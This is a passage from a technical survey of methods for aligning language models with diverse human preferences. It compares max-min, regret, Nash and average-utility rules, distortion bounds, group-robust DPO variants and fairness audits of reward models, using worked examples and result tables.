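In the first section's example, answer A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, B is the reverse, and C is worth 0.6 to both. A max-min policy chooses C. Suppose the developer halves the minority's values, so that B is worth 0.5 to the minority and C 0.3. Nobody's ranking of the answers changes, but the minority now appears worse off than the majority under C. If the policy gives B with probability $q$ and C otherwise, the majority gets $0.6(1-q)$ and the minority gets $0.3+0.2q$. The lower of the two values is highest when they are equal, at $q=0.375$, so the max-min policy gives B 37.5% of the time and the majority's value falls from 0.6 to 0.375.

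The frequency of people's choices contains some information about how strongly they feel. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with utility $u$ chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(s\,[u(y_1)-u(y_2)]\big),$$

where $s$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. If one group's utilities are half as large as another's and its $s$ is twice as large, both groups make every choice with the same probability. A fitted reward estimates the product of $s$ and $u$, so a group that chooses carelessly looks like a group that cares little. Developers who compare fitted rewards across groups are assuming that $s$ is the same in all of them.

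The level of each group's rewards is arbitrary too, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which answers the group would choose. According to Wang and colleagues, some researchers fix the level by subtracting each group's lowest reward for a prompt, while others subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. With the first approach, an answer that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the model could also give answer D, an insult worth 0 to the majority and −1 to the minority. Resetting the minority's lowest value to zero raises its other values to 1 for A, 2 for B and 1.6 for C. The minority then never appears worse off than the majority, and max-min selects A, the minority's least favorite of the original answers. Language models can produce any string of words, so some terrible answer could always set the zero point.

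### Minimizing the largest regret

A group's regret is how far its result falls short of the best it could have had. In *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024), the developer minimizes the largest regret of any group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_k\;\big[R_k(\pi_k^*)-R_k(\pi)\big].$$

Here $R_k$ is group $k$'s expected reward and $\pi_k^*$ is the policy trained for that group alone. A constant added to the group's rewards cancels in the subtraction. Answer D has no effect either, because it is nobody's favorite.

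Chidambaram and colleagues argue against max-min with an example in which two users value three responses at (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0, 10, 1). Max-min selects the third response because its lowest reward is 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the second. The first user gets 0.01 more than from the second response, and the second user gets 9 less. The regret rule selects the second response because its largest regret is 0.01, compared with 9 for the third.

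But regret also depends on the scale. If the first user's values were a thousand times larger, at 0, 10 and 20, the second response would have a regret of 10, and the rule would switch to the third response even though the user's ranking had not changed. In the example with A, B and C, halving the minority's values halves its regret, so the regret rule gives A with probability 2/7 and C otherwise. This rescaling therefore helps the minority under max-min but harms it under the regret rule.

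A developer could divide each group's regret by the difference in value between its best and worst answers. Halving the values would then have no effect, but answer D would matter again. Answer D doubles the minority's range from 1 to 2, which halves its regret and moves the policy toward A.

Wang and colleagues describe their method, MPO, as max-min, but their normalization turns it into a regret rule. From each group's reward they subtract

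$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the highest reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve for that group. What remains is the group's shortfall from its own best policy, with a minus sign. MPO therefore minimizes the largest shortfall, and like other regret rules it gives more influence to a group whose fitted rewards are further apart.

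### Finding hidden groups with DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues apply the regret rule when the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. Their clustering method, EM-DPO, resembles the one in MaxMin-RLHF but fits a policy for each group instead of a reward model. It also divides each annotator among the groups. If $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of annotators in group $k$, and $P_k(c)$ is the probability that the group's policy implies for a choice $c$, annotator $h$ belongs to group $k$ with weight

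$$\gamma_{hk}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_{c\,\text{by}\,h}P_k(c)}{\sum_l \eta_l\prod_{c\,\text{by}\,h}P_l(c)}.$$

Suppose there are two equally large groups, and one group's policy gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7, while the other's gives each 0.5. The annotator's weights in the two groups are 58% and 42% after one comparison, and 97% and 3% after ten. The developer then trains each group's policy with the DPO loss, counting each comparison in proportion to the annotator's weight in that group, and repeats the weighting and training.

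A second method, MinMax-DPO, combines the policies into one. The developer can infer each group's rewards from its policy, up to a constant for each prompt, and so calculate how much each group would lose under every other group's policy. The developer then chooses among the policies at random, with probabilities set to make the largest loss to any group, called its regret, as small as possible. This requires no further training of the language model, but it can miss a compromise. If the majority's policy always gives A and the minority's always gives B, no mixture of the two ever gives the compromise C, and the best mixture leaves each group with 0.5 instead of 0.6. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe how to train a new policy that could learn to give C, but this requires the developer to generate text at every training step and score it with all the group policies.

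A revised version, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), shows that pairwise comparisons can hide the groups completely. Suppose half of the annotators value three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. If each person makes one comparison, every answer wins half the time against each of the others, as if nobody had a preference. But when choosing their favorite of all three, these annotators pick the middle answer 12% of the time, while indifferent annotators would pick it 33% of the time.

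Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three or more answers can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The result requires that rewards be linear in the features of the answers, that the features vary enough, and that the prompts and answers people see be unrelated to their preferences. The last condition is unlikely to hold on a service where people write their own prompts. Asking each person many pairwise questions also works, but the number of questions must grow with the number of parameters in the reward model.

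### Averages, products and ranked minimums

Max-min and regret rules both focus on one group at a time, whereas a utilitarian developer maximizes average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the average reward across types of user is the best target for a single policy, and that developers cannot learn it from anonymous comparisons. It also reports that even a little information about annotators improves the result, and that full feedback from every type is enough to learn the best policy.

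The Nash rule maximizes the product of the groups' utilities, so a change is worthwhile if one group gains more in proportion than another loses. In the earlier example, a policy can reach only one of two goals at a time, one worth 10 to the first group and the other worth 1 to the second. Max-min gives each group 0.91. Under the Nash rule, the policy pursues each goal half the time, which gives the groups 5 and 0.5. Leximin, which extends max-min by next considering the second-worst group, gives the same result as max-min here.

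The table applies four rules to A, B and C. In the last column, answer D is available and each group's lowest value is zero.

| Rule | Original values | Minority's values halved | Answer D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, groups weighted equally | C | A | C |
| Highest product (Nash) | C | C | A 58%, C 42% |
| Highest minimum (max-min) | C | B 37.5%, C 62.5% | A |
| Smallest largest regret | C | A 29%, C 71% | C |

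All four rules select the compromise when the original values are correct. Averages and regrets depend on the scale, the Nash rule depends on the zero point, and max-min depends on both. Comparisons provide neither, so max-min needs more additional information than the other three rules.

In 2024, Zhong and others proved bounds on how much data a developer needs to optimize utilitarian, Nash and leximin welfare from several parties' comparisons. In Brodkey and colleagues' description, the developer estimates a separate reward for each party from labeled data and then trains one policy for all of them. The analysis assumes that the parties' rewards depend on a small number of shared features and that the data cover the candidate policies well enough to evaluate them. Shared features let a small party benefit from everyone else's data, but they may work poorly for a minority that judges answers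 by something nobody else cares about.

Park and others, also in 2024, studied both personalization and aggregation. For personalization, they learn a reward model for each user, and they need less data because they share features among users or sort users into clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues note that Park and others also combine the estimated rewards into a single reward for the whole population.

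### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Choosing the utilitarian rule does not make the average utility observable. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion, a concept from the study of voting. If $U(\pi)$ is the average utility of users under policy $\pi$, a method's distortion is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi}U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{learned}})}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility that the best policy would give them. When a KL limit applies, the best policy must respect it too. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same $s$, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons.

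If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s)=\frac{s/4}{\sigma(s)-\frac12}=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is 1.08 for $s=1$, 2.5 for $s=5$ and 5 for $s=10$. The loss grows as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal less about strength. With $s=5$, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99% of the time. With a difference of only 0.1, the figure is 62%. The weaker preference is a tenth as strong but moves the probability away from 50% by a quarter as much.

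Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population in which a small minority loses. With $s=5$, suppose 97.5% of users get a utility of 0.01 from every answer except one, which is worth nothing to them. The other 2.5% get 1 from that answer and nothing from the rest. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every answer wins half of its comparisons with every other. The minority's answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the comparison data don't show this. If there are many answers, a developer who guesses will almost always miss it.

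Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. Despite its name, this method doesn't use the Nash rule for welfare. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. To prove the result, Gölz and colleagues bound the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines, which gives, for any answers $x$ and $y$,

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{s}{4}\,U(x)-\big(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(y).$$

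If $x$ comes from the learned policy and $y$ from the best one, the left side averages at least zero, because no policy beats the learned one. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average utility is at most $D(s)$ times the learned policy's. This bound holds for every population, every way of choosing which answers to compare, and every KL limit.

Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, it selects the answer with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most $D(s)^2$, or 6.4 for $s=5$. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which most people prefer answer $c$, then $a$, then $b$, and a tiny minority wants only $b$. Almost all comparisons in the data involve $c$, so the rewards of $a$ and $b$ depend on how often each beats $c$. The majority almost never chooses $a$ over $c$, so the minority's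 votes are enough to give $b$ a higher reward than $a$. The starting model hardly ever produces $c$, and the KL limit keeps $c$ rare, so RLHF is left with $a$ and $b$ and chooses $b$.

With $s=10$, a minority of one user in 4,000 is enough. Average utility is then about 400 times lower than with $a$, and nearly everyone else is worse off. Nash learning would choose $a$, which wins 73% of its direct comparisons with $b$.

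### Why ordinary RLHF may do better than this

The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answered the question for a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before training the policy. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

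Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces it. In a representative setting, Oko and colleagues proved that the distortion is of order $sB$, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $s$, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF fail. The distributions nearly match when developers collect comparisons of their own model's answers, but they may differ greatly when developers reuse a public dataset of other models' answers.

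The reply defends RLHF as a way to maximize average utility, but the average can be high even when a minority is badly served. In the first section's example, answer A has the highest average, 0.8, but gives the minority nothing. A method that chose A would still have no distortion in that population.

### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues extended the theory from the population to its groups. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, applies when the model can see which groups a user belongs to. For one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, it learns probabilities for the answers that depend on the user's groups. Let $W_k$ be the average utility of group $k$ and $W_k^*$ the highest that the group could get from any single set of probabilities within the KL limit. With high probability, the learned policy then satisfies, for every group at once,

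$$W_k(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{W_k^*}{D(s)}-\text{error}_k .$$

The error approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows. Each group therefore gets the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, measured against that group's best result.

If every user belonged to exactly one group, a developer could run Nash learning separately for each group. But ten overlapping groups, such as women, parents and people over 60, can produce 1,024 combinations, and most would have very little data. Brodkey and colleagues keep one set of probabilities for each group and give each user a weighted mixture of the sets for their groups. Each comparison from a user updates all of that user's groups, and a group gains weight if its probabilities would have done better than the mixture. The amount of data needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Comparing an answer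 from the current policy with a random alternative also reduces the bound on the number of comparisons, by a factor equal to half the number of possible answers.

The factor $D(s)$ is the best possible if group membership gives no information about preferences. If members of a group mostly agree, the guarantee is much stronger. Suppose that $s=5$ and that a group's members would get 0.90 on average from their individual favorites and 0.85 from the best single set of probabilities. The general bound guarantees them 0.34 with unlimited data. A second theorem, which accounts for the small difference between 0.90 and 0.85, guarantees 0.77.

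Group Robust Preference Optimization also tells the model the user's group, but it minimizes only the largest loss. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best result, and their guarantee covers that group too. The guarantee requires information about each user's groups, which could come from the user's settings or saved memory, and it assumes that everyone has the same $s$.

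No method can give such a guarantee when all groups must receive the same answer, which is the situation MaxMin-RLHF addresses. If five groups each want a different answer and get nothing from the others, some group gets at most a fifth of its best result.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on scores that 3,369 people had given to four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and evaluated six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. For each group, they divided the best possible average rating by the average rating it got. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population, and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. The worst-off group therefore did worse with Nash learning for the whole population than with random coffees. The simulated people always chose the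 coffee they had rated higher, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. The researchers had picked the groups partly because their preferences seemed to differ, so the gain may be smaller for other groups.

### Small groups with extreme preferences

Max-min and regret rules can protect minorities because they ignore group size. For the same reason, a very small group can determine the result, as in Harsanyi's objection to maximin. Wang and colleagues point out that if one group has a lower reward than every other group for every response, a max-min policy without normalization depends largely on that group's reward. That group may not be badly served, since its reward model may just have a lower zero point.

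The normalization expresses each group's rewards through the probabilities that the group's best policy assigns to responses. Because these probabilities add up to one for each group, no group's normalized rewards can be lower than another's for every response.

The strength of preferences still matters. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer the first of two answers by a reward of 1, while 1% prefer the second by a reward of 10. With $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, MPO's rule gives the second answer 88% of the time, although the average reward favors the first by almost ten to one. This result may be reasonable if the second answer warns of a danger that only a few people face. But the fitted difference of 10 could also come from annotators who apply one simple rule without exception, and their choices would not show which explanation is right.

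One reply is to limit what any group can demand. The mixed objective of Ramesh and colleagues already caps each group's weight. Brodkey and colleagues describe another approach, by Latham and Moharrami, which maximizes the welfare of the whole population subject to a minimum level for each protected group. A group that has reached its minimum has no further claim, however strong its preferences are. The developer has to decide which groups to protect and how high to set the minimum. Setting the minimum again requires an absolute scale, so this approach makes the implicit choice of zero point explicit.

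### Annotators who exaggerate

Every rule in the table gives annotators some reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the minority makes its choices as if C were worth only 0.45 to it instead of 0.6. The max-min policy then gives B 13% of the time to compensate, which raises the minority's true value from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers the majority's to 0.52. The majority could gain in the same way by exaggerating alone. If both groups exaggerate, C appears worse than an even mixture of A and B, so the policy gives A and B half the time each, and both groups end up with 0.5 instead of 0.6.

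Max-min and regret give groups incentives to exaggerate in different ways. Under max-min with the lowest value set to zero, a group can gain by choosing less consistently, because its fitted rewards shrink and it appears worse off. Under the regret rule, it can gain by choosing more consistently, because its possible losses then appear larger. To exploit either rule, annotators would need to know which one the developer uses, and a single paid annotator has little influence on a group's reward model. An organized group that supplies most of the data in its own cluster is a more serious risk.

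A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. In 2025, Buening and others proved that any strategyproof RLHF method with $k$ labelers achieves only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. They therefore proposed an approximately strategyproof method that estimates each labeler's reward parameters and uses the median. Suppose seven labelers weight conciseness between 0 and 0.2 and two weight it at 1. The median stays at or below 0.2 even if those two claim a weight of 100. It would also stay there if the two were honest and badly needed short answers. Using the median stops a minority from gaining by exaggeration, but it also removes most of the minority's influence.

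Brodkey and colleagues mention a compromise by Kim and others, which chooses each group's favorite answer with a probability proportional to the group's size and limits how much anyone can gain by misreporting. In the example with A, B and C, this proportional rule would choose A 80% of the time and B 20%. The minority would get 0.2, which is more than it would get under A alone and a third of what it would get under C.

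## How well the methods work for small groups and real annotators

Max-min and regret rules both need an estimate of what each group wants, and for a minority that estimate is based on little data. If the minority is also the worst-off group, MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy on the least accurate of its reward models. Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment avoided this problem by giving simulated groups equal amounts of data. Few researchers have tested worst-group training on real annotators, and some of their tests don't measure how well the worst-off group is served.

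### Too little data about the group that needs protection

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the movie-review experiment from MaxMin-RLHF with minorities that supplied between 1% and 20% of the data. The smaller the minority, the less the reviews matched its preferences. Its results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used in the original experiment.

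MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. If group $u$ supplies $N_u$ comparisons and rewards are linear, the bound on the error of its reward model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with a 1% minority, the minority's bound is about ten times the majority's. If the minority's reward model is inaccurate, the method can fail to identify the minority as the worst-off group, and it can train toward answers that the minority doesn't want.

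Other methods have the same weakness. Jian and Yang prove a bound on the error in the parameters learned by their robust form of DPO, and it shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons from that group, however much data the others supply. *STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that preference datasets usually contain few observations per group, so changing every group's weight can amplify noise. It suggests raising the weights only of groups that keep doing worse than the rest, but leaves applying this to preference data for later work.

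### Learning from what groups have in common

Mukherjee and colleagues let a small group borrow from everyone else's data. In SharedRep-RLHF, group $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y)=\langle \phi(x,y),\,B\,w_u\rangle .$$

The vector $\phi$ is a language model's numerical description of the prompt and response. Each of the $K$ columns of $B$ represents a trait that people may care about, such as brevity, and $w_u$ contains group $u$'s weights on those traits, which add up to one. Comparisons from all groups help estimate $B$, so a group's own comparisons are mainly needed to estimate $w_u$. In one experiment, $K$ was 16 and $\phi$ had 1,280 entries. A separate linear reward would have 1,280 parameters to estimate from the minority's data, while the shared version has 15 free weights. Training then maximizes the lowest group reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

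According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the error bound for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That can't be true of very small groups, because only a group's own comparisons reveal its weights. If a group supplied a single comparison, a million comparisons from other people would not show how it balances brevity against correctness. Using other groups' data reduces how much data a minority has to supply, but the minority still has to supply some.

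They also calculate how many comparisons are enough to learn a nearly optimal max-min policy. Ordinary RLHF needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best result. The max-min objective needs an additional number proportional to $1/\Delta^4$ to identify the worst-off group, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly that group differs from the next candidate. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies this additional number by sixteen.

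The definition of $\Delta$ is questionable, however. Mukherjee and colleagues identify the worst-off group as the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over the possible answers. A group that values two answers at 5 each has a perfectly even ideal policy, but is better off than a group that values them at 0 and 1. The result is therefore a rough indication that finding the worst-off group can take a lot of resources, not a reliable formula for how much it takes.

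The experiments used two tasks. For movie reviews, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For school mathematics problems, both groups' scores gave 20% of the weight to correctness, with the other 80% going to brevity for the majority and to asking guiding questions for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

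| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF, which builds each group's reward from a few shared traits, closed nearly half of the gap to the true-reward policy on reviews. On mathematics, it helped most with a 5% minority, which preferred its answers to the true-reward policy's 25% of the time, compared with 5% for MaxMin-RLHF's answers. MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics when the minority was 15% or 20%. Once a group has enough data of its own, restricting its reward to a few shared traits may lose more accuracy than it gains.

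The mathematics results are noisy, though. SharedRep-RLHF's score fell as the minority supplied more data, and MaxMin-RLHF did better with 1% than with 5%. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. The tests also favored a shared representation, because both groups cared about brevity in one task and about correctness in the other. A minority whose preferences had nothing in common with the majority's would gain little from it.

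### Real people from seven countries

A group's distinctive preferences are hard to learn from real raters, even with a separate reward model for the group. PRISM is a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot answers and described themselves in a survey. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to train a reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. They started from a general reward model and measured how often each version predicted the choices of new raters from the same country. The table gives averages over the seven countries.

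| Reward model | All comparisons | Comparisons where raters disagreed with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on the disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Oh and colleagues' method, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The general model scored 58.6% on all comparisons, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the country's own data. That training captured little of how the country's raters differed from others. Training only on the disagreements did capture this, but the resulting model did worse overall than guessing, because it learned to reverse the general model's judgments even where the raters agreed with them.

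Oh and colleagues drop many of the comparisons that the general model already predicts and give less weight to the strongest disagreements. With their sharpness setting at 1, a comparison gets a weight of 0.14 if the general model scores the rejected answer 2 points higher than the chosen one. They reason that a choice against a strong consensus is more likely to be a mistake. Hashimoto and colleagues' form of DRO instead gives high-loss examples more weight. If the raters meant what they chose, Oh and colleagues' rule gives less weight to the preferences that most distinguish a minority.

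Annotators may rate answers inconsistently by mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only large differences, so it doesn't show how common they are. But even a few such errors can distort what a method learns about a group with only a hundred comparisons.

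### A bias that every annotator shares

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) applied group DRO to MultiPref, one of the few public preference datasets that record which annotator made each judgment. The dataset has 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators, with four annotators judging each comparison. The paper treated each annotator as a separate group, so groups had 136 judgments on average.

Ferrara and colleagues found that group DRO did not stop a model from learning the annotators' preference for long answers. With a model of half a billion parameters, answers averaged 289 tokens (words or parts of words) before preference training, 385 after DPO and 390 after group DRO. With an eight-billion-parameter model, they averaged 378 tokens after DPO and 381 after group DRO. Group DRO shifts weight between annotators, so it has little effect on a preference that nearly all of them share. The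 main results don't include the loss of the worst-off annotator, which group DRO is meant to reduce, so they don't show whether the method protects anyone.

In a second test with planted biases, Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators formed three equal classes. All three classes favored women's names. Two favored names associated with Black people, and the third disfavored those names. Before preference training, the model used each kind of name about half the time. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

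| Method | Woman's name | Name associated with Black people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96% | 99% |
| Group DRO, with the true classes as groups | 93% | 94% |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 92% | 70% |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias per attribute | 55% | 61% |

Ferrara and colleagues again attribute group DRO's small effect to a shared bias, which reweighting can't remove. This fits the gender result but not the race result, where a third of the annotators wanted the opposite of what the model learned. Group DRO did reduce the shift more for race than for gender. On the larger model, it removed 18% of the race shift and 4% of the gender shift, but the model still chose the majority's kind of name 90% of the time. The test is artificial, and the content of the answers also affected each class's loss, but it clearly shows that a minority of a third can gain little influence over the feature it disagrees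 about even when group DRO has correct labels.

EM-DPO, which infers groups from annotators' choices, put between 54 and 58 of the 60 annotators into one group. The actual groups of annotators differed only in how they reacted to a name, which probably made them harder to find than the sharply different groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment. EM-DPO's lower figure for race came from mixing in a policy with the opposite bias, and that figure varied widely between runs.

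BA-DPO adds a number to the DPO loss for how much annotators favor a feature that the developer has named, so the policy doesn't have to learn that preference. It removed between 81% and 95% of the planted shifts, and about half of the extra length on MultiPref. A version with a separate number for each annotator recovered the planted biases with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, so a developer could use it to find which annotators the shared policy misrepresents. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that one can learn from annotators' choices only how they differ. If everyone prefers long answers, the developer can't tell from the data whether length is a bias or a benefit, and has to decide.

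### Gaps between demographic groups in existing reward models

Audits of public reward models show more clearly which groups are badly served, though nobody trained these models with a worst-group objective. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine reward models on PRISM. They measured how often each model ranked pairs of answers as the user had, then recorded the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates in percentage points.

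| Trait | Smallest gap in any model | Largest gap in any model | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |

The largest gaps between groups are not always the best established, because the difference between the highest and lowest rates tends to grow with the number of groups, and rates for small groups are unreliable. For example, one model's 10.1-point gap between religious groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.22). The evidence for gaps by ethnicity and location is stronger, but the significance test treats every comparison as independent when each person contributed several.

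Other audits examine how reward models score texts that mention different groups. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested, though the differences were smaller in the best-performing models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) held a response fixed and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. A current reward model scored the response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. A reward model can have this kind of bias against a group even if it predicts the choices of that group's members well.

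Li and colleagues also tried to repair two of the models with a method called FaRM. It uses pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote to controversial questions while imitating members of different groups. FaRM trains the reward model further toward giving both answers in a pair the same score, with a penalty that keeps the model's parameters close to their original values. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. General performance fell by about 8%, and the second model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons dropped from 84.9% to 73.9%.

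A smaller gap doesn't prove that the worst-off group gained. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy FaRM's fairness term perfectly but be useless to everyone, so the method needs the penalty. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for poorly served groups and fell slightly for some well-served ones, so the gap didn't shrink only because well-served groups lost. But their main results give only the average gap, so readers can't compare the gains with the losses. FaRM also trains the reward model not to favour one group's views over another's, whereas max-min training requires information about what each group prefers.

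### Normalizing rewards by cluster

Group Relative Policy Optimization, the other method abbreviated GRPO, generates several responses to a prompt and scores each by subtracting the average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely. The "group" in the name refers to these responses, not people.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this procedure favors users who are easy to please. They sort users into clusters and compare each reward $R_i$ with the past rewards of the user's cluster $p$:

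$$\tilde A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the running mean and standard deviation. Suppose one cluster's rewards average 0.8 and another's 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A response with a reward of 0.4 gets −4 if the user belongs to the first cluster and +1 if the user belongs to the second. Halving all of a cluster's rewards changes nothing, so the method avoids one of the scale problems of max-min. It gives no priority to the worst-off cluster, however, and it lets the model see each user's profile, so the clusters don't have to share an answer.

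The main test used MovieLens, a record of the movies that about 6,000 people watched. Qwen3-8B had to pick from a short list the movie each person watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Normalizing by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Inferring a hidden preference variable for each user | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
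| Personalized version | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points and the gap shrank by 1.2, so the worst cluster probably improved too, but most of the inequality remained. In another comparison on the same dataset, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Assigning people to clusters at random removed the benefit. Using more clusters helped up to about 20, after which some had too little data, so the method still has difficulty with small groups. The test also had a correct answer for every user, so it gives little evidence about how the method handles disputed questions.

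### Choosing cautious answers

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the trained model unchanged and apply DRO when it answers. The model writes several candidate answers, and each candidate $y$ receives several ratings $R_1,\dots,R_n$. DARC's basic rule selects the candidate with the highest value of

$$V_\kappa(y)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\kappa R_i(y)}\Big).$$

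This is the lowest value that an adversary could produce by shifting weight between raters, where the value is the weighted average rating plus a KL penalty for departing from equal weights. A larger $\kappa$ makes the rule more cautious. Suppose four people all rate one answer 7, and rate another 10, 10, 10 and 2. The second answer has the higher mean, 8, but with $\kappa=1$ its value is 3.4, so the rule picks the first. With $\kappa=0.1$ its value is 7.3, so the rule picks the second.

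The most successful variant chooses the answer that raters disagree about least among those whose values are close to the best. Zou and colleagues compared it with choosing the answer with the highest mean, and used one set of people to select the answers and another to evaluate them.

| Measure | Highest mean | DARC variant |
|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Disagreement between raters (standard deviation) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
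| Average over the worst 10% of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |

Penalizing disagreement raised the average rating from 7.62 to 8.34 on the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement. With few ratings, the candidate with the highest measured mean is often one that the raters happened to overrate, and the penalty avoids some of these mistakes.

This test takes its worst 10% over prompts rather than people. DARC has no information about who belongs to which group, so the same minority could be dissatisfied with every answer without any single prompt having a very low average. Human ratings are also unavailable in normal use, so Zou and colleagues reword each candidate answer several times and measure how much a reward model's score varies. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, but only 0.41 after they controlled for average reward and length. A reward model that has never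 learned a minority's view may give an offensive answer consistently high scores, and DARC would then fail to detect the disagreement.

### Robustness to noise can work against a minority

Many papers on "robust" preference learning use DRO against errors in the data. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, study datasets in which annotators rank a whole list of answers. They suppose that an adversary can replace a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded ranking with any other, which gives the loss

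$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\ell(\sigma).$$

The worst ranking $\sigma$ is always the reverse of the model's current one, so a computer can find it by sorting. Training then penalizes overconfidence in any ranking. The method helped most when the rankings had severe errors at the top. It does not use groups of people, and it treats every annotator's labels the same way.

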